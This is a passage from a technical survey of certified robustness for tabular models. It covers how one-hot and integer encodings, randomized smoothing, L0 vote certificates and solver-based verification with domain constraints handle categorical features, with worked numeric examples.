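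The average r* on this data was 0.028 for ordinary boosted trees and 0.046 for robustly trained trees, each over 50 rows. If the trees split the 0/1 columns at 0.5, a perturbation this small can't move a soil type or wilderness area column across a split. A certificate at 0.028 then concerns only the ten numeric columns, such as elevation, slope and distance to the nearest road. The hillshade indices run from 0 to 255, and 0.028 of that full range is an error of about 7 points in each index. The certificate would not cover a wrong soil type, which is a plausible mapping error.

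Raising the radius above 0.5 would replace this gap with many impossible rows. The 44 columns have about 17.6 trillion patterns of zeros and ones, and only 160 of them (4 areas times 40 soils) have exactly one area and one soil.

Robust training may push such a model toward the columns that the ball can't reach. Chen and colleagues trained against a radius of 0.2, and their method penalises a numeric split when many training rows lie within 0.2 of its threshold. No row lies within 0.2 of a split at 0.5 in a 0/1 column, so soil-type splits carry no penalty. The robust model could have gained some of its larger radius by relying more on soil type, which would make it more exposed to a mapping error. The published averages don't show whether it did, because an average r* of 0.046 is consistent with both possibilities.

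If a table has only categorical columns and the model splits them all at 0.5, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at any radius below 0.5. The same was true of the tumour scores at radii below half a step.

### Encodings that give categories an order

A whole-number code puts all the categories in one column. If 11 occupations have the codes 0 to 10, one step is 0.1 after scaling, and a ball of radius 0.15 lets an applicant move from code 3 to code 2 or 4 but not to 9. The numbering is arbitrary, so this restriction doesn't reflect real differences between occupations. Renumbering them changes which switches the certificate covers, and giving neighbouring codes to occupations that the model treats alike could raise the certified radius. According to *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks that respect a table's rules, neural networks often use one-hot columns to avoid imposing an arbitrary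 order.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses codes of this kind. The system turns a network flow, a record of one exchange between two computers, into text and has a language model classify it as normal traffic or a type of attack. Li certifies it by randomized smoothing, adding Gaussian noise only to the columns that an attacker can set directly. One of the three datasets, RT-IoT2022, has a protocol column with 3 codes and a service column with 66. Adjacent codes are 0.5 apart for the protocol and about 0.015 apart for the service. An L2 radius of 0.05 therefore covers a change of up to three service codes in either direction if nothing else changes, but it covers no change of protocol.

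Li places both columns in the same "conservative regime" as packet counts, where rounding to a whole number makes almost no difference. That works for counts, since 1,001 packets is close to 1,000, but services 12 and 13 aren't similar just because their numbers are adjacent. Li also treats network ports as counts, which raises the same problem. Ports 22 and 23 are neighbours but usually serve different programs, while a web server may listen on port 443 or port 8443, which are 0.12 apart when the full range of 65,535 is scaled to 1.

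Whole-number codes have one advantage over one-hot columns when the verifier accepts a box. If the interval for the occupation column runs from 0 to 10 and the thresholds are whole numbers, the box contains every occupation and no row with two occupations or none. The arbitrary order of the codes therefore does no harm for trees, as long as the interval covers the whole list.

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of the training rows in that category. Suppose past borrowers in regions A, B and C defaulted at rates of 8%, 9% and 30%, so the column holds 0.08, 0.09 and 0.30. A ball of radius 0.05 around a borrower in region A contains region B but not C. The ball therefore covers only switches between regions with similar past default rates, which are likely to matter least to the model. Distances also change whenever the lender retrains on new data. A region with 20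 past borrowers and 2 defaults has the value 0.10, and one more default would have made it 0.15. A radius of 0.05 on this column can be a sensible allowance for that kind of sampling error, but the certificate should then be presented as covering sampling error, not borrowers who move to another region.

Many neural networks learn an embedding, a short list of numbers for each category, and adjust it during training along with the other weights. *CaFA* attacks one such network, TabNet, and has to handle its embeddings separately from one-hot columns. Distances between learned embeddings depend on the model and can change with every training run. Even their scale is arbitrary. If an engineer divides every embedding by ten and multiplies the next layer's weights by ten, the network's predictions stay the same, but the categories are ten times closer together and a fixed radius covers more of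 them. Radii in two models' embedding spaces are therefore not comparable unless someone builds the embeddings so that distances measure something outside the model, such as the cost of each switch to an attacker.

Some tree libraries need no encoding because a split can test directly whether a category belongs to a set, such as {employed, retired}. The column then has no number line, so a numeric radius has no meaning for it. A verifier can still use the box method if it gives each leaf a set of allowed categories instead of an interval. Checking leaves two at a time is exact for intervals but not for these sets. For example, {employed, retired}, {retired, student} and {employed, student} overlap in pairs, but no applicant belongs to all three. A verifier that checks only pairs would accept the combination. Its certificates would still be sound, but it would raise false alarms.

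Gower's distance is one proposal for treating numeric and categorical columns alike. It divides the difference in each numeric column by that column's range, scores each categorical column 0 if the category is the same and 1 if not, and averages the results. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, suggests it after finding that one-hot encoding strongly affected how many columns the attacks changed. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) also suggests it, although it favors one-hot encoding over whole-number codes. Gower's distance removes fractional categories and arbitrary orders, but it still counts a change of category the same as moving a numeric column across its whole range. In a table of 20 columns, a Gower radius of 0.05 permits any one change of category, or a move in income from the lowest value in the data to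 the highest.

### Binary flags and the intrusion-detection argument

Li makes a plausible argument that, for yes/no columns, true robustness is at least as strong as the certified bound. Network packets carry flags, single bits that open, close or reset a connection. In the CIC-IDS-2018 data, five flags are among the 14 columns that Li lists as directly controllable by an attacker. The paper reports certified accuracy at L2 radii up to 0.15. At 0.15, two language models reach 71% and 59% on a test set of 160 flows. Li argues that a flag has to move by 0.5 before rounding turns a 0 into a 1, so an attacker limited to 0.15 can't flip one.

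The argument is correct about distance. No valid row within 0.15 of a flow has a different flag, and the certificate also covers fractional flags that no packet can carry, so the nearest valid row with another label is at least 0.15 away. But an attacker can flip a flag by changing one bit in a packet header, which puts the altered row at distance 1, where the certificate doesn't cover it. The argument treats the budget as a limit on the attacker, when it limits only the certificate. Li classifies flags as features an attacker can set precisely, so the flipped flag is in the realistic set and is a missed change.

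A worked case shows how little such a certificate has to do with flags. The radius depends on the share p of noisy copies that receive the winning label:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice p is a lower confidence bound on that share. With σ = 0.25, noise pushes a given flag past 0.5 in only 2.3% of copies, so all five flags keep their original values in about 89% of them. Now imagine a detector that labels a certain flow an attack only if all five flags have exactly the values they have now. It would still win 89% of the vote, for a radius of about 0.31, or about 0.21 after the allowance for Li's sample of 200 copies and 99.9% confidence. The detector would hold a valid certificate at 0.15, and an attacker could escape it by flipping any one flag.

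More noise can bring flag changes inside the certificate. With 200 copies, the largest possible radius is about 1.83σ. This is 0.46 at σ = 0.25 and 0.91 at σ = 0.5, both less than the distance of 1 that a real flip requires. At σ = 1 the limit is 1.83, enough to cover three flag flips. In Li's tests at σ = 1, one model's median radius reached the limit on the HIKARI-2021 data, so at least half of its certificates cover flipping both flag types that the attacker controls there. On CIC-IDS-2018, the other model's median radius was 0.958, so more than half of its certificates don't cover even one flip.

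These figures assume that flags are 0 or 1 after scaling, as Li describes them. The paper also describes dividing columns by their standard deviation. On that scale, the two values of a flag are at least 2 apart, and about 10 apart if the flag is set in 1% of flows, so the certificates would cover even fewer flips. Li leaves a rigorous treatment of mixed columns to future work and points to discrete noise, which leads to the certificates that count changed columns.

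Li also excluded two well-known datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. One-hot encoding expands them to 122 and 193 columns, respectively, but the attack budget applies to the original features, so it is unclear what a given radius permits. This is a fair reason to exclude them, and it applies to any certificate whose radius is chosen before encoding but computed after it.

### Attacks that produce invalid categories

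Silva and colleagues tested attacks designed for images on a table with one-hot columns. They reduced GeNIS, a network traffic dataset, to four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. A CatBoost model, an ensemble of boosted trees, classified the data with 99.74% accuracy. They then attacked 1,000 random test rows with two versions of each attack. The original version could change any column to any value. The constrained version added a repair step after the attack, which set the highest value among each feature's one-hot columns to 1 and the others to 0, and rounded the byte count.

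| Attack | Predictions changed, original version | Predictions changed, repaired rows |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM (respects categories by design) | not applicable | 89.2% |

The original HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 into the connection-state columns, which should hold only 0 or 1. It also put nonzero values in roughly 800 rows of each state column, for a total above 8,000, though 1,000 rows should have only 1,000 because each row has one state. Silva and colleagues' tool discounts a result when the altered rows are far from the originals or break the one-hot rules, and it cut this attack's score from 81.8% to 0.12%.

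Ignoring validity can mislead a tester in either direction. The raw 81.8% is a poor measure of vulnerability because most of the rows behind it can't exist. With those rows discounted, the model looks much too safe. Its overall score averaged 83 out of 100 with the original attacks and 65 with the attacks suited to tables, and its worst-case score fell from 73 to 13. The low worst-case score reflects A2PM, which changed more predictions with valid categories than HopSkipJump did with impossible ones. The median A2PM row was at a distance of 2.05, where switching one category counts as 2, so the typical attack probably switched a single category and barely changed the numeric values.

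The test covers one model on one dataset, and Silva and colleagues ran the image attacks with default settings and did not state a radius. It therefore doesn't measure what lies inside a ball of radius 0.05, though it does indicate what such a ball would leave out. If the model splits its one-hot columns at 0.5, a certificate at any radius below 0.5 treats the protocol and the connection state as fixed, so it doesn't cover an attack that changes either of them.

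## Certificates that count how many categories change

A certificate can cover changes of category if it uses an L0 budget, which limits how many columns change but not how far each one moves. Because the budget has no unit, it doesn't depend on min-max scaling, outliers or the order in which the occupations are numbered. *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) recommends L0 analysis for tables for this reason. The budget should count columns of the original table, because every switch of category changes two one-hot columns.

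When only categories can change and the budget is small, a program can certify a row by running the model on every row within the budget. The Adult census table has eight categorical columns with between 2 and 42 categories each, so every row has 94 neighbours that differ in exactly one category and 3,296 that differ in exactly two. If the model gives all of them the same label as the original row, that row has an exact certificate for two changes. This works for any kind of model. A budget of three adds another 58,282 rows, which is slow for a whole test set but still possible.

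Numerical columns have far too many values to try them all. A mixed table therefore needs two budgets that apply at the same time, a number r₀ of categories that may change and a norm radius r for the numerical columns. If all columns shared an L0 budget of 1, the certificate would cover a jump in income from the lowest value to the highest but not small errors in two columns at once. With a tree ensemble, an engineer could run the box method once for each categorical neighbour, so 95 runs per row would cover one change of category on Adult. Some models allow a much shorter calculation.

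### Adding up the worst drops

The simplest case is an ensemble of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Wang and colleagues observe that the score of such an ensemble is a sum of contributions, one per column, so the worst change to one column doesn't depend on the others. To find the worst result of K changes, a verifier computes the most each column can lower the score and subtracts the K largest drops. The check is exact and takes little longer than sorting the drops.

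Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, apply this method to categorical columns. They give each column a stump with an output between 0 and 1 for every category. The model averages the stumps' outputs and predicts the positive class if the average is above 0.5. If the ensemble has M stumps, and a column's stump outputs q for the current category and l for the category with the lowest output, changing that column lowers the average by at most (q − l)/M.

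Suppose 10 stumps have an average of 0.62 for an applicant, so the model approves her. Three of the stumps read categorical columns.

| Categorical column | Output now | Lowest possible output | Drop in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The worst single change is to column B, which leaves the average at 0.55. The worst pair is A and B, which leaves it at 0.49. The row therefore has a certificate for one change but not for two. If all the categories are possible, the model refuses an applicant who differs only in A and B, so the failure to certify two changes is not a false alarm.

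The drops add up only because stumps don't interact. In deeper trees, a change of occupation can alter the effect of a change of region, so the drops can't simply be added. Horváth and colleagues can't certify arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, but they consider this limitation to be of little practical relevance because earlier work found such ensembles more sensitive to norm-bounded changes. It may matter more to a lender, because a stump ensemble can't learn that a large debt is risky only when income is low. A lender who wants that rule has to compute the ratio of debt to income as a separate column.

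### How randomized smoothing works

The numerical columns need a different tool, randomized smoothing. The smoothed model adds random noise to copies of a row and returns the label that the base model gives them most often. If that label's share p is above one half, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives the L2 radius from the intrusion-detection example, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Uniform noise between −λ and λ in each column gives an L1 radius, R = 2λ(p − 1/2).

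The guarantee holds because moving a row only shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the row moves a short way, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share can't fall far. In the worst case, the base model's other answers all lie on the side toward which the row moves. After a move of length δ the share is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

which reaches one half when δ = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

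The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a lender who deploys the base model has no guarantee. For most models, p must also be estimated by sampling, which limits the radius that can be certified. The limit was 1.83σ with Li's 200 copies, and it rises only to about 3.8σ with the more usual 100,000. Horváth and colleagues show the effect on a model that distinguishes images of the digits 1 and 5. With σ = 0.5, sampling certifies none of the images at a radius of 2, while calculating p exactly for the same model certifies 65.3% of them.

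### The joint certificate for stumps

The exact calculation is possible because each stump uses only one column and the noise in each column is independent. Horváth and colleagues first combine all the stumps on the same column into one step function. For each step, the normal distribution gives the probability that the noisy value falls there. The program then goes through the columns one at a time, updating a table of every possible running total and its probability. To keep the table small, it rounds the outputs to a grid, typically of 100 values. After the last column, the table holds the exact distribution of the ensemble's average under noise.

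The categorical columns receive no noise. For a budget of r₀ changes, the program adds up the r₀ largest drops and shifts the whole distribution down by the total. (For a row in the other class, it shifts the distribution up by the largest rises.) The share that remains above 0.5 gives the numerical radius. The applicant above might have this distribution:

| Average under noise | Share of noisy copies | After one change (−0.07) | After two changes (−0.13) |
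|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.53 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.56 | 10% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.62 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.66 | 25% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| **Share above 0.5** | **99%** | **85%** | **25%** |
| **L2 radius at σ = 0.25** | **0.58** | **0.26** | **none** |

Allowing a category to change reduces the distance that the numerical columns can move within the certificate. The certificate at (r₀ = 1, r = 0.25) covers every row in which any one category differs and the numerical columns have moved by a total L2 distance of up to 0.25.

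Horváth and colleagues tested this on two tables, Adult and Credit. Adult has 8 categorical and 6 numerical columns, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Credit has 13 categorical and 7 numerical columns and concerns the risk of default. (The main text lists 7 categorical columns for Credit, apparently a mix-up with the numerical count.) The researchers divided each numerical column by its standard deviation, so a radius of 0.25 allows one column to change by a quarter of its standard deviation if the others don't change. They report balanced certified accuracy, the average of the two classes' certified accuracies.

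| Dataset | Categories that may change | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | model without categories | 74.9% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Adult | 0 | 77.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| Adult | 1 | 66.0% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| Adult | 2 | 51.4% | 46.2% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| Adult | 3 | 36.7% | 31.4% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
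| Credit | model without categories | 56.1% | 44.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Credit | 0 | 74.1% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| Credit | 1 | 52.7% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 34.7% |
| Credit | 2 | 29.3% | 26.0% | 23.8% | 16.8% | 13.0% |
| Credit | 3 | 13.6% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

By this measure, a model that always gives the same answer would get 50% at every budget, since it is right and stable for one class and wrong for the other. On Adult, the stump ensemble beats that figure for one categorical change and small numerical errors. On Credit, it does so for one change only if the numbers stay fixed, and even that result is probably too favorable to the method. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five splits of the data, the Credit average was 65.3% with no change and 48.2% with one. The Adult averages barely moved.

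Horváth and colleagues conclude that categorical columns make a model much more robust to numerical changes. On Credit at radius 1.5, the model with categories reaches 53.4% and the model without them 5.0%, but this comparison uses r₀ = 0, which favors a model that relies on categories because they can't change. The rows with r₀ of 1 or more are a fairer test. Adding categories still helps there at larger radii, even with two changes, but on Adult at radius 0.25 the mixed model with one change reaches 61.7%, below the 65.7% of the model without categories.

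The categorical stumps in these experiments output only 0.375 or 0.625, depending on which class is more common in the category. Each column therefore has an equal vote, and changing one category can reverse at most one vote. Stumps with free outputs were slightly more accurate on unaltered rows but much weaker in the worst case, because one very informative column could swing the result. With equal votes, the result depends on how many columns agree. On Mushroom, a table of 22 categorical columns describing edible and poisonous mushrooms, ordinary certified accuracy falls only from 90.6% to 70.5% as the budget rises from 0 to 3. Mammo, a biopsy dataset, has just 2 categorical and 3 numerical columns, so a budget of two allows every category to change. Allowing a single change there cuts balanced certified accuracy from 78.1% to 46.7%.

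### Hybrid randomized smoothing

The method for stumps requires access to the model's internals. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify any model by adding noise to both numerical and categorical columns. They add Gaussian noise to the numerical values. Each categorical value stays the same with probability 1 − β and otherwise changes to one of the other categories at random. They use β = 0.25 by default.

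Separate certificates for the numbers and the categories don't cover changes to both at once, because each assumes that the other kind of column stays fixed. Suppose the lender's base model approves 99% of the noisy copies of an employed applicant. If only her numbers change, the certified radius is 2.33σ, and after a move of length σ at least 91% of copies are still approved. If only her employment status changes, to one of the four other categories, at least 88% are still approved. If both changes happen at once, only 62% are guaranteed to be approved. With the changed category, the largest certified radius for the numbers is 1.40σ, so it would be false to claim that the certificate covers a category change combined with any move of up to 2.33σ.

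The joint formula finds the worst model that is consistent with the observed share p. For a noisy set of categories z, let

γ(z) = p(z | x′) / p(z | x),

the ratio of the probability of getting z from the altered row x′ to that of getting it from the original row x. In the example, γ is 1/12 for "employed", 12 for "retired" if that is the new category, and 1 for the other three. The Gaussian noise has a similar ratio, and the product of the two measures how typical a noisy copy is of the altered row. The worst model approves the copies with the smallest product, up to some limit t, and refuses the rest. If the numbers move by r, the limit t solves

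Σ p(z | x) × Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) ln(t/γ(z)) ) = p,

where the sum runs over all values of z. The guaranteed share for the altered row is then

V = Σ p(z | x′) × Φ( (σ/r) ln(t/γ(z)) − r/(2σ) ).

The verifier computes V for each permitted change of categories and certifies the row if the smallest V is above the decision threshold, here one half. A single limit applies to the product of the two ratios. Delattre and colleagues prove that no pair of separate limits can reproduce it in general, so separate certificates don't combine.

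This method is more general than the stump method but less precise. It uses only p, so it has to allow for the worst model with that share. In the example, the radius would fall from 2.33σ to 1.40σ even for a model that ignores employment status. The share needed to certify one change also rises with the number of categories. At β = 0.25, with the numeric values fixed, p must be above 83% for a column with two categories, 96% for five and 99.6% for 42. Because p is estimated from samples, the certificate is also probabilistic, while the stump certificate is exact.

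Delattre and colleagues ran a small sanity check on the Adult dataset, with a linear support vector machine (a weighted sum of the columns) as the base model. Their budget counts changed fields, not one-hot columns. Certified accuracy stays above 30% up to an L2 radius of 1.9 when no categories may change, but when two may change, the method certifies nothing beyond a radius of 0.75. The curve for one change lies between these because each larger budget includes the smaller ones.

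These are ordinary certified accuracies, and about three quarters of the people in Adult belong to the lower income class, so a constant model would score about 75% at every budget. Horváth and colleagues also report ordinary figures for their stumps: 19.1% at radius 1.5 with no categories changed, and 11.0% at radius 1.0 with two changed. The newer method does better when the categories are fixed, and the older one does better when two of them change. The base models and noise settings differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but an exact worst drop should help most when categories change.

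The 2026 paper overstates its novelty. It describes existing smoothing theory as treating continuous and discrete inputs in isolation, but Horváth and colleagues, whom it doesn't cite, published joint certificates for numerical and categorical columns in 2022, using the same Adult data. The paper also makes a narrower claim to the first certificate of this type for any model under joint changes to text and images. The 2022 work doesn't conflict with that claim, because it covers only stumps and adds no noise to categories.

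### Certifying by votes

Hammoudeh and Lowd certify an L0 budget over all columns, numerical and categorical, without any noise. Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the columns into groups that don't overlap, trains one submodel on each group and lets the submodels vote. A changed column can affect only the submodel that reads it. If that submodel switches sides, the leading label loses a vote and a rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. The number of changes that the prediction withstands is therefore half the lead, rounded down:

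r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

where the lead is first reduced by one if a tie would go to the runner-up. If 14 of 21 submodels approve an applicant and 7 refuse, the lead is 7 and r is 3. After three reversals the vote is still 11 to 10.

The same count also covers corrupted training data. If someone corrupts three columns in every training row and in the applicant's row, at most three submodels change. This guarantee suits tables whose columns come from different suppliers, any of which might be compromised.

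The researchers compared their method with randomized ablation, a form of smoothing for L0 budgets that makes up to 100,000 copies of each row and hides all but a random subset of the columns in each copy. The two tabular tasks were predicting temperature (Weather) and house prices (Ames). A prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true price.

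| | Weather (128 columns) | Ames (352 columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Median certified changes, feature partition aggregation | 4 | 3 |
| Median certified changes, randomized ablation | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy at that median, feature partition aggregation | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy at that median, randomized ablation | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Time per row, feature partition aggregation | 0.0001 s | 0.00035 s |
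| Time per row, randomized ablation | 0.31 s | 0.38 s |

A median of 4 means that at least half the test rows had a correct prediction that could withstand four changed columns. Part of the advantage may come from using boosted trees as submodels, while ablation had to use linear models because trees don't work well with hidden columns. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method also did better with linear submodels.

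Both tables are wide, and a narrow one would leave far fewer columns for each submodel. A certificate for r changes needs at least 2r + 1 submodels, so certifying three changes on a credit table with 20 columns takes seven submodels with about three columns each. If income and debt go to different submodels, no submodel can compare them. If the one-hot columns for employment are spread over several submodels, one change of category can reverse two votes, so a certificate for three encoded columns guarantees only one change of category. Keeping all of a feature's one-hot columns in the same submodel avoids this.

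### What a count leaves out

An L0 budget counts every change equally, whether it is correcting a job title or forging a university degree. A budget of 2 therefore includes pairs of changes that hardly anyone could make but excludes three trivial ones. Weighting each change by its difficulty and limiting the total weight, instead of the number of changes, addresses this problem.

The budget also treats every category as equally reachable from every other. An applicant may move from employed to retired, but no one goes from widowed to never married. The stump method can account for this by having the verifier look for the lowest output only among the categories reachable from the current one. In the example with 10 stumps, suppose the categories that column B can realistically change to have outputs no lower than 0.4. Its drop is then 0.04 instead of 0.07. The two largest drops add up to 0.10,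 so the average after both changes is 0.52 and the row has a certificate for two changes.

Even a small count can matter, because a fraudster may need only one false entry, as the A2PM attack on network traffic suggested. On Adult, Horváth and colleagues' balanced figure falls by 11.5 points when one category may change and the numerical features stay fixed. Their check of the categories is exact, so in each row behind that loss, some change to a single category reverses a correct prediction.

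## Restricting the check to rows that can exist

When a certificate fails, an exact verifier returns a counterexample, but that row may be impossible, like the loan application above that was neither sole nor joint. A domain constraint is a rule that every valid row obeys, such as "exactly one employment status". If Ω is the set of rows that obey all the rules, the verifier looks for a row x′ with

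x′ ∈ B, x′ ∈ Ω and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

and certifies x if there is none. Adding a rule can only remove counterexamples. It may therefore turn a failure into a certificate, but never the reverse.

### A counterexample that breaks a rule

Suppose a credit table records how many accounts an applicant has open and how many she has ever had. Both counts in her row are 5, and each may be off by up to 1, which gives nine combinations. Three of these are impossible because she would have more accounts open than she has ever had. The model adds the outputs of two small trees and approves her if the sum is above 0. The first tree outputs 0.5 for at most 5 open accounts and −0.2 for more. The second outputs 0.1 if she has ever had at most 5 accounts and 0.4 if she has had more.

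| | 4 open | 5 open | 6 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 in total** | 0.6 | 0.6 (impossible) | −0.1 (impossible) |
| **5 in total** | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 (impossible) |
| **6 in total** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Without the rule "open ≤ total", the row fails verification because the model refuses an applicant with 6 open accounts and a total of 4 or 5. Both counterexamples are impossible. With the rule, the lowest remaining score is 0.2 and the row has a certificate. Models can easily contain errors like this one because the training data has no such rows to correct the model's score.

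A narrower box wouldn't help. The six possible combinations include values from 4 to 6 in both columns, so any box that contains them all also contains the three impossible ones. The fast check for stumps fails for a related reason. It finds the worst value of each column separately, which here gives an impossible combination of 6 open accounts and a total of at most 5. If only a few columns are linked, the verifier can treat them as one unit and find their worst valid combination, which gives the 0.2 above. But a rule that links every column removes the shortcut, as an L1 budget does.

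### Writing the rules for a solver

A solver is a general program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, translate a tree ensemble into such a list, with one variable W for each tree's output and one variable F for their sum. The two trees above become

(open ≤ 5 and W₁ = 0.5) or (open > 5 and W₁ = −0.2),

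(total ≤ 5 and W₂ = 0.1) or (total > 5 and W₂ = 0.4),

F = W₁ + W₂.

The user then adds the perturbation set (both counts between 4 and 6) and the unwanted outcome (F ≤ 0). The solver returns a counterexample, such as 6 open accounts out of 5, unless the constraints include "open ≤ total". With that condition, no values satisfy all the constraints, and the solver's result of "unsatisfiable" is the certificate.

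Mixed-integer programs, which combine linear inequalities with whole-number variables, usually give each leaf a 0/1 variable instead. Exactly one of these variables per tree equals 1, which marks the chosen leaf. The column values must lie in that leaf's box, and the score is the sum of the chosen leaves' outputs. Either way, most domain constraints take one more line each.

| Kind of rule | Example | Line for the solver | Can the box method handle it? |
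|---|---|---|---|
| Range | age from 18 to 100 | 18 ≤ age ≤ 100 | Yes, by shortening the interval |
| Whole numbers | number of loans | declare the variable an integer | Yes, after rounding the thresholds |
| Fixed column | country of birth | x = its current value | Yes, with a width of 0 |
| One-way change | past defaults can't fall | x ≥ its current value | Yes, with a one-sided interval |
| One category per field | employment status | e₁ + … + e₅ = 1, each 0 or 1 | Yes for one tree, with some false alarms for ensembles |
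| Order of two columns | open and total accounts | open ≤ total | Yes, with an extra test |
| Other arithmetic relation | total is open plus closed | total = open + closed | Only with false alarms |
| If-then rule | students are at most 35 | age ≤ 35 + M(1 − student) | Yes, if there are few rules |

In the last row, "student" is a 0/1 column and M is a large number, such as 100. If the applicant is a student, the age limit is 35. Otherwise it is 135, which excludes nobody.

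For an order rule such as open ≤ total, the verifier must check that two leaves from different trees overlap and that the overlap contains a row that satisfies the rule. It does if the smallest number of open accounts in the overlap is no larger than the largest total. Checking leaves in pairs is enough for this rule, because any conflict is between a minimum on open accounts and a maximum on the total. It isn't enough when a rule links three columns. Suppose total = open + closed, and three leaves require at least 6 open accounts, at least 2 closed ones and at most 7 in total. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but all three can't, so checking in pairs can raise false alarms, as it can for sets of categories.

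If-then rules split the perturbation set into boxes. The rule about students gives one box of non-students of any age and one of students up to 35, and the row is certified if the verifier certifies both. Each rule can double the number of boxes, so twenty rules might require a million checks.

Ratios are harder. A column for debt divided by income must satisfy ratio × income = debt, which multiplies two unknowns, so a solver for linear conditions can't use it directly. It can use a looser condition, such as a range for the ratio. If debt lies between 9,000 and 10,000 euros and income between 30,000 and 35,000, the ratio must lie between 0.257 and 0.334. This range allows some rows whose ratio doesn't match their debt and income, but it excludes no correct row, so a certificate that uses it is safe.

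### What the solver costs

Exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete and stays so when linear rules are added, though a given rule can make a particular search slower or faster. Devos and colleagues' program shortens the search by first removing branches that the conditions make unreachable. If a question concerns men aged 32 or older, the program removes every branch for ages under 23. When the solver runs out of time, the program splits the remaining rows at one of the model's thresholds and tries each part separately.

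This method gives partial results when it doesn't finish, since a half shown to contain no counterexample is certified even if the other half is unsolved. Devos and colleagues suggest that an expert could then add rules to exclude any unsolved regions that are physically impossible. That saves time, but it also tempts the user to exclude regions because they are hard to solve.

Recent work on solvers for tree ensembles has mostly come from research on counterfactual explanations, which show a refused applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. With two labels, the size of that change is r* measured over the permitted rows, so an exact search for it is also a verifier. A heuristic search gives only an upper bound on r*, as an attack does. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which heuristics returned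 changes more than 10 times as large as the smallest one.

Their own program uses constraint programming, which rules out values for each variable until a solution or a contradiction remains. For each numeric value, it stores only the interval between two neighbouring thresholds, because the trees can't distinguish values within one interval. The user can fix columns, allow changes in one direction only, restrict a column to certain values and require one category per field. A rule that links numeric columns would undo some of this simplification, since whether open accounts exceed total accounts may depend on where each value lies within its interval.

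The researchers compared this program with exact alternatives on ten datasets of 5 to 57 columns and three types of ensemble, and no method was fastest in every case.

| Method | Where it did best |
|---|---|
| Constraint programming | Best overall, across ensemble types and distances |
| MaxSAT (true-or-false variables, with the cost as weighted conditions) | Random forests of moderate size in which each tree casts one vote, and tables with many ordered columns |
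| Mixed-integer programming | Ensembles that add up scores, with a moderate number of thresholds per column, if one model serves many queries |

Khouna and colleagues require the new label to win by a small margin, which is sensible when the program is used to advise an applicant. In certification, the verifier should count ties and near-ties as failures, because the model may still change its decision on a row that the solver ignores for falling short of the margin.

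### When a rule removes real rows

Leaving out a correct rule is safe because the extra impossible rows can cause only false alarms, but a wrong rule removes rows that can occur, so the certificate doesn't cover them. A certificate for B ∩ Ω covers the realistic set S only if S lies inside both B and Ω.

A rule is correct only if it holds for the rows that reach the model, which may differ from the facts they describe. Nobody has 6 open accounts out of 5, but if a credit register updates the open count every month and the total every quarter, a row with those values can arrive, and the model in the example refuses it. The certificate obtained with "open ≤ total" then gives false assurance. One-way rules have the same weakness. A borrower's age can't fall, but a clerk who corrects a typing error may lower the recorded age.

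The lender can enforce the rule by checking it before the model runs. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on neural networks for tables, describes a system in which a monitor quarantines any input that violates a constraint. With such a check, rows with 6 open accounts out of 5 would never reach the model, so the certificate could safely leave them out. The lender would still have to decide what happens to those applicants.

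Rules about which rows can exist matter only for rows that fail the plain check. A cautious procedure therefore checks the plain box first, adds rules only for the rows that fail, and records which rules each certificate needed. If a rule later turns out to be wrong, only the certificates that relied on it have to be withdrawn.

Contradictory rules cause a worse error. No row satisfies them, so the solver finds no counterexample and reports a proof for every model. The same happens for a single applicant if no row in the region around hers obeys the rules. Before trusting a proof, the user should run the solver without the condition on the label to confirm that it finds a permitted row, and check that the applicant's own row is permitted.

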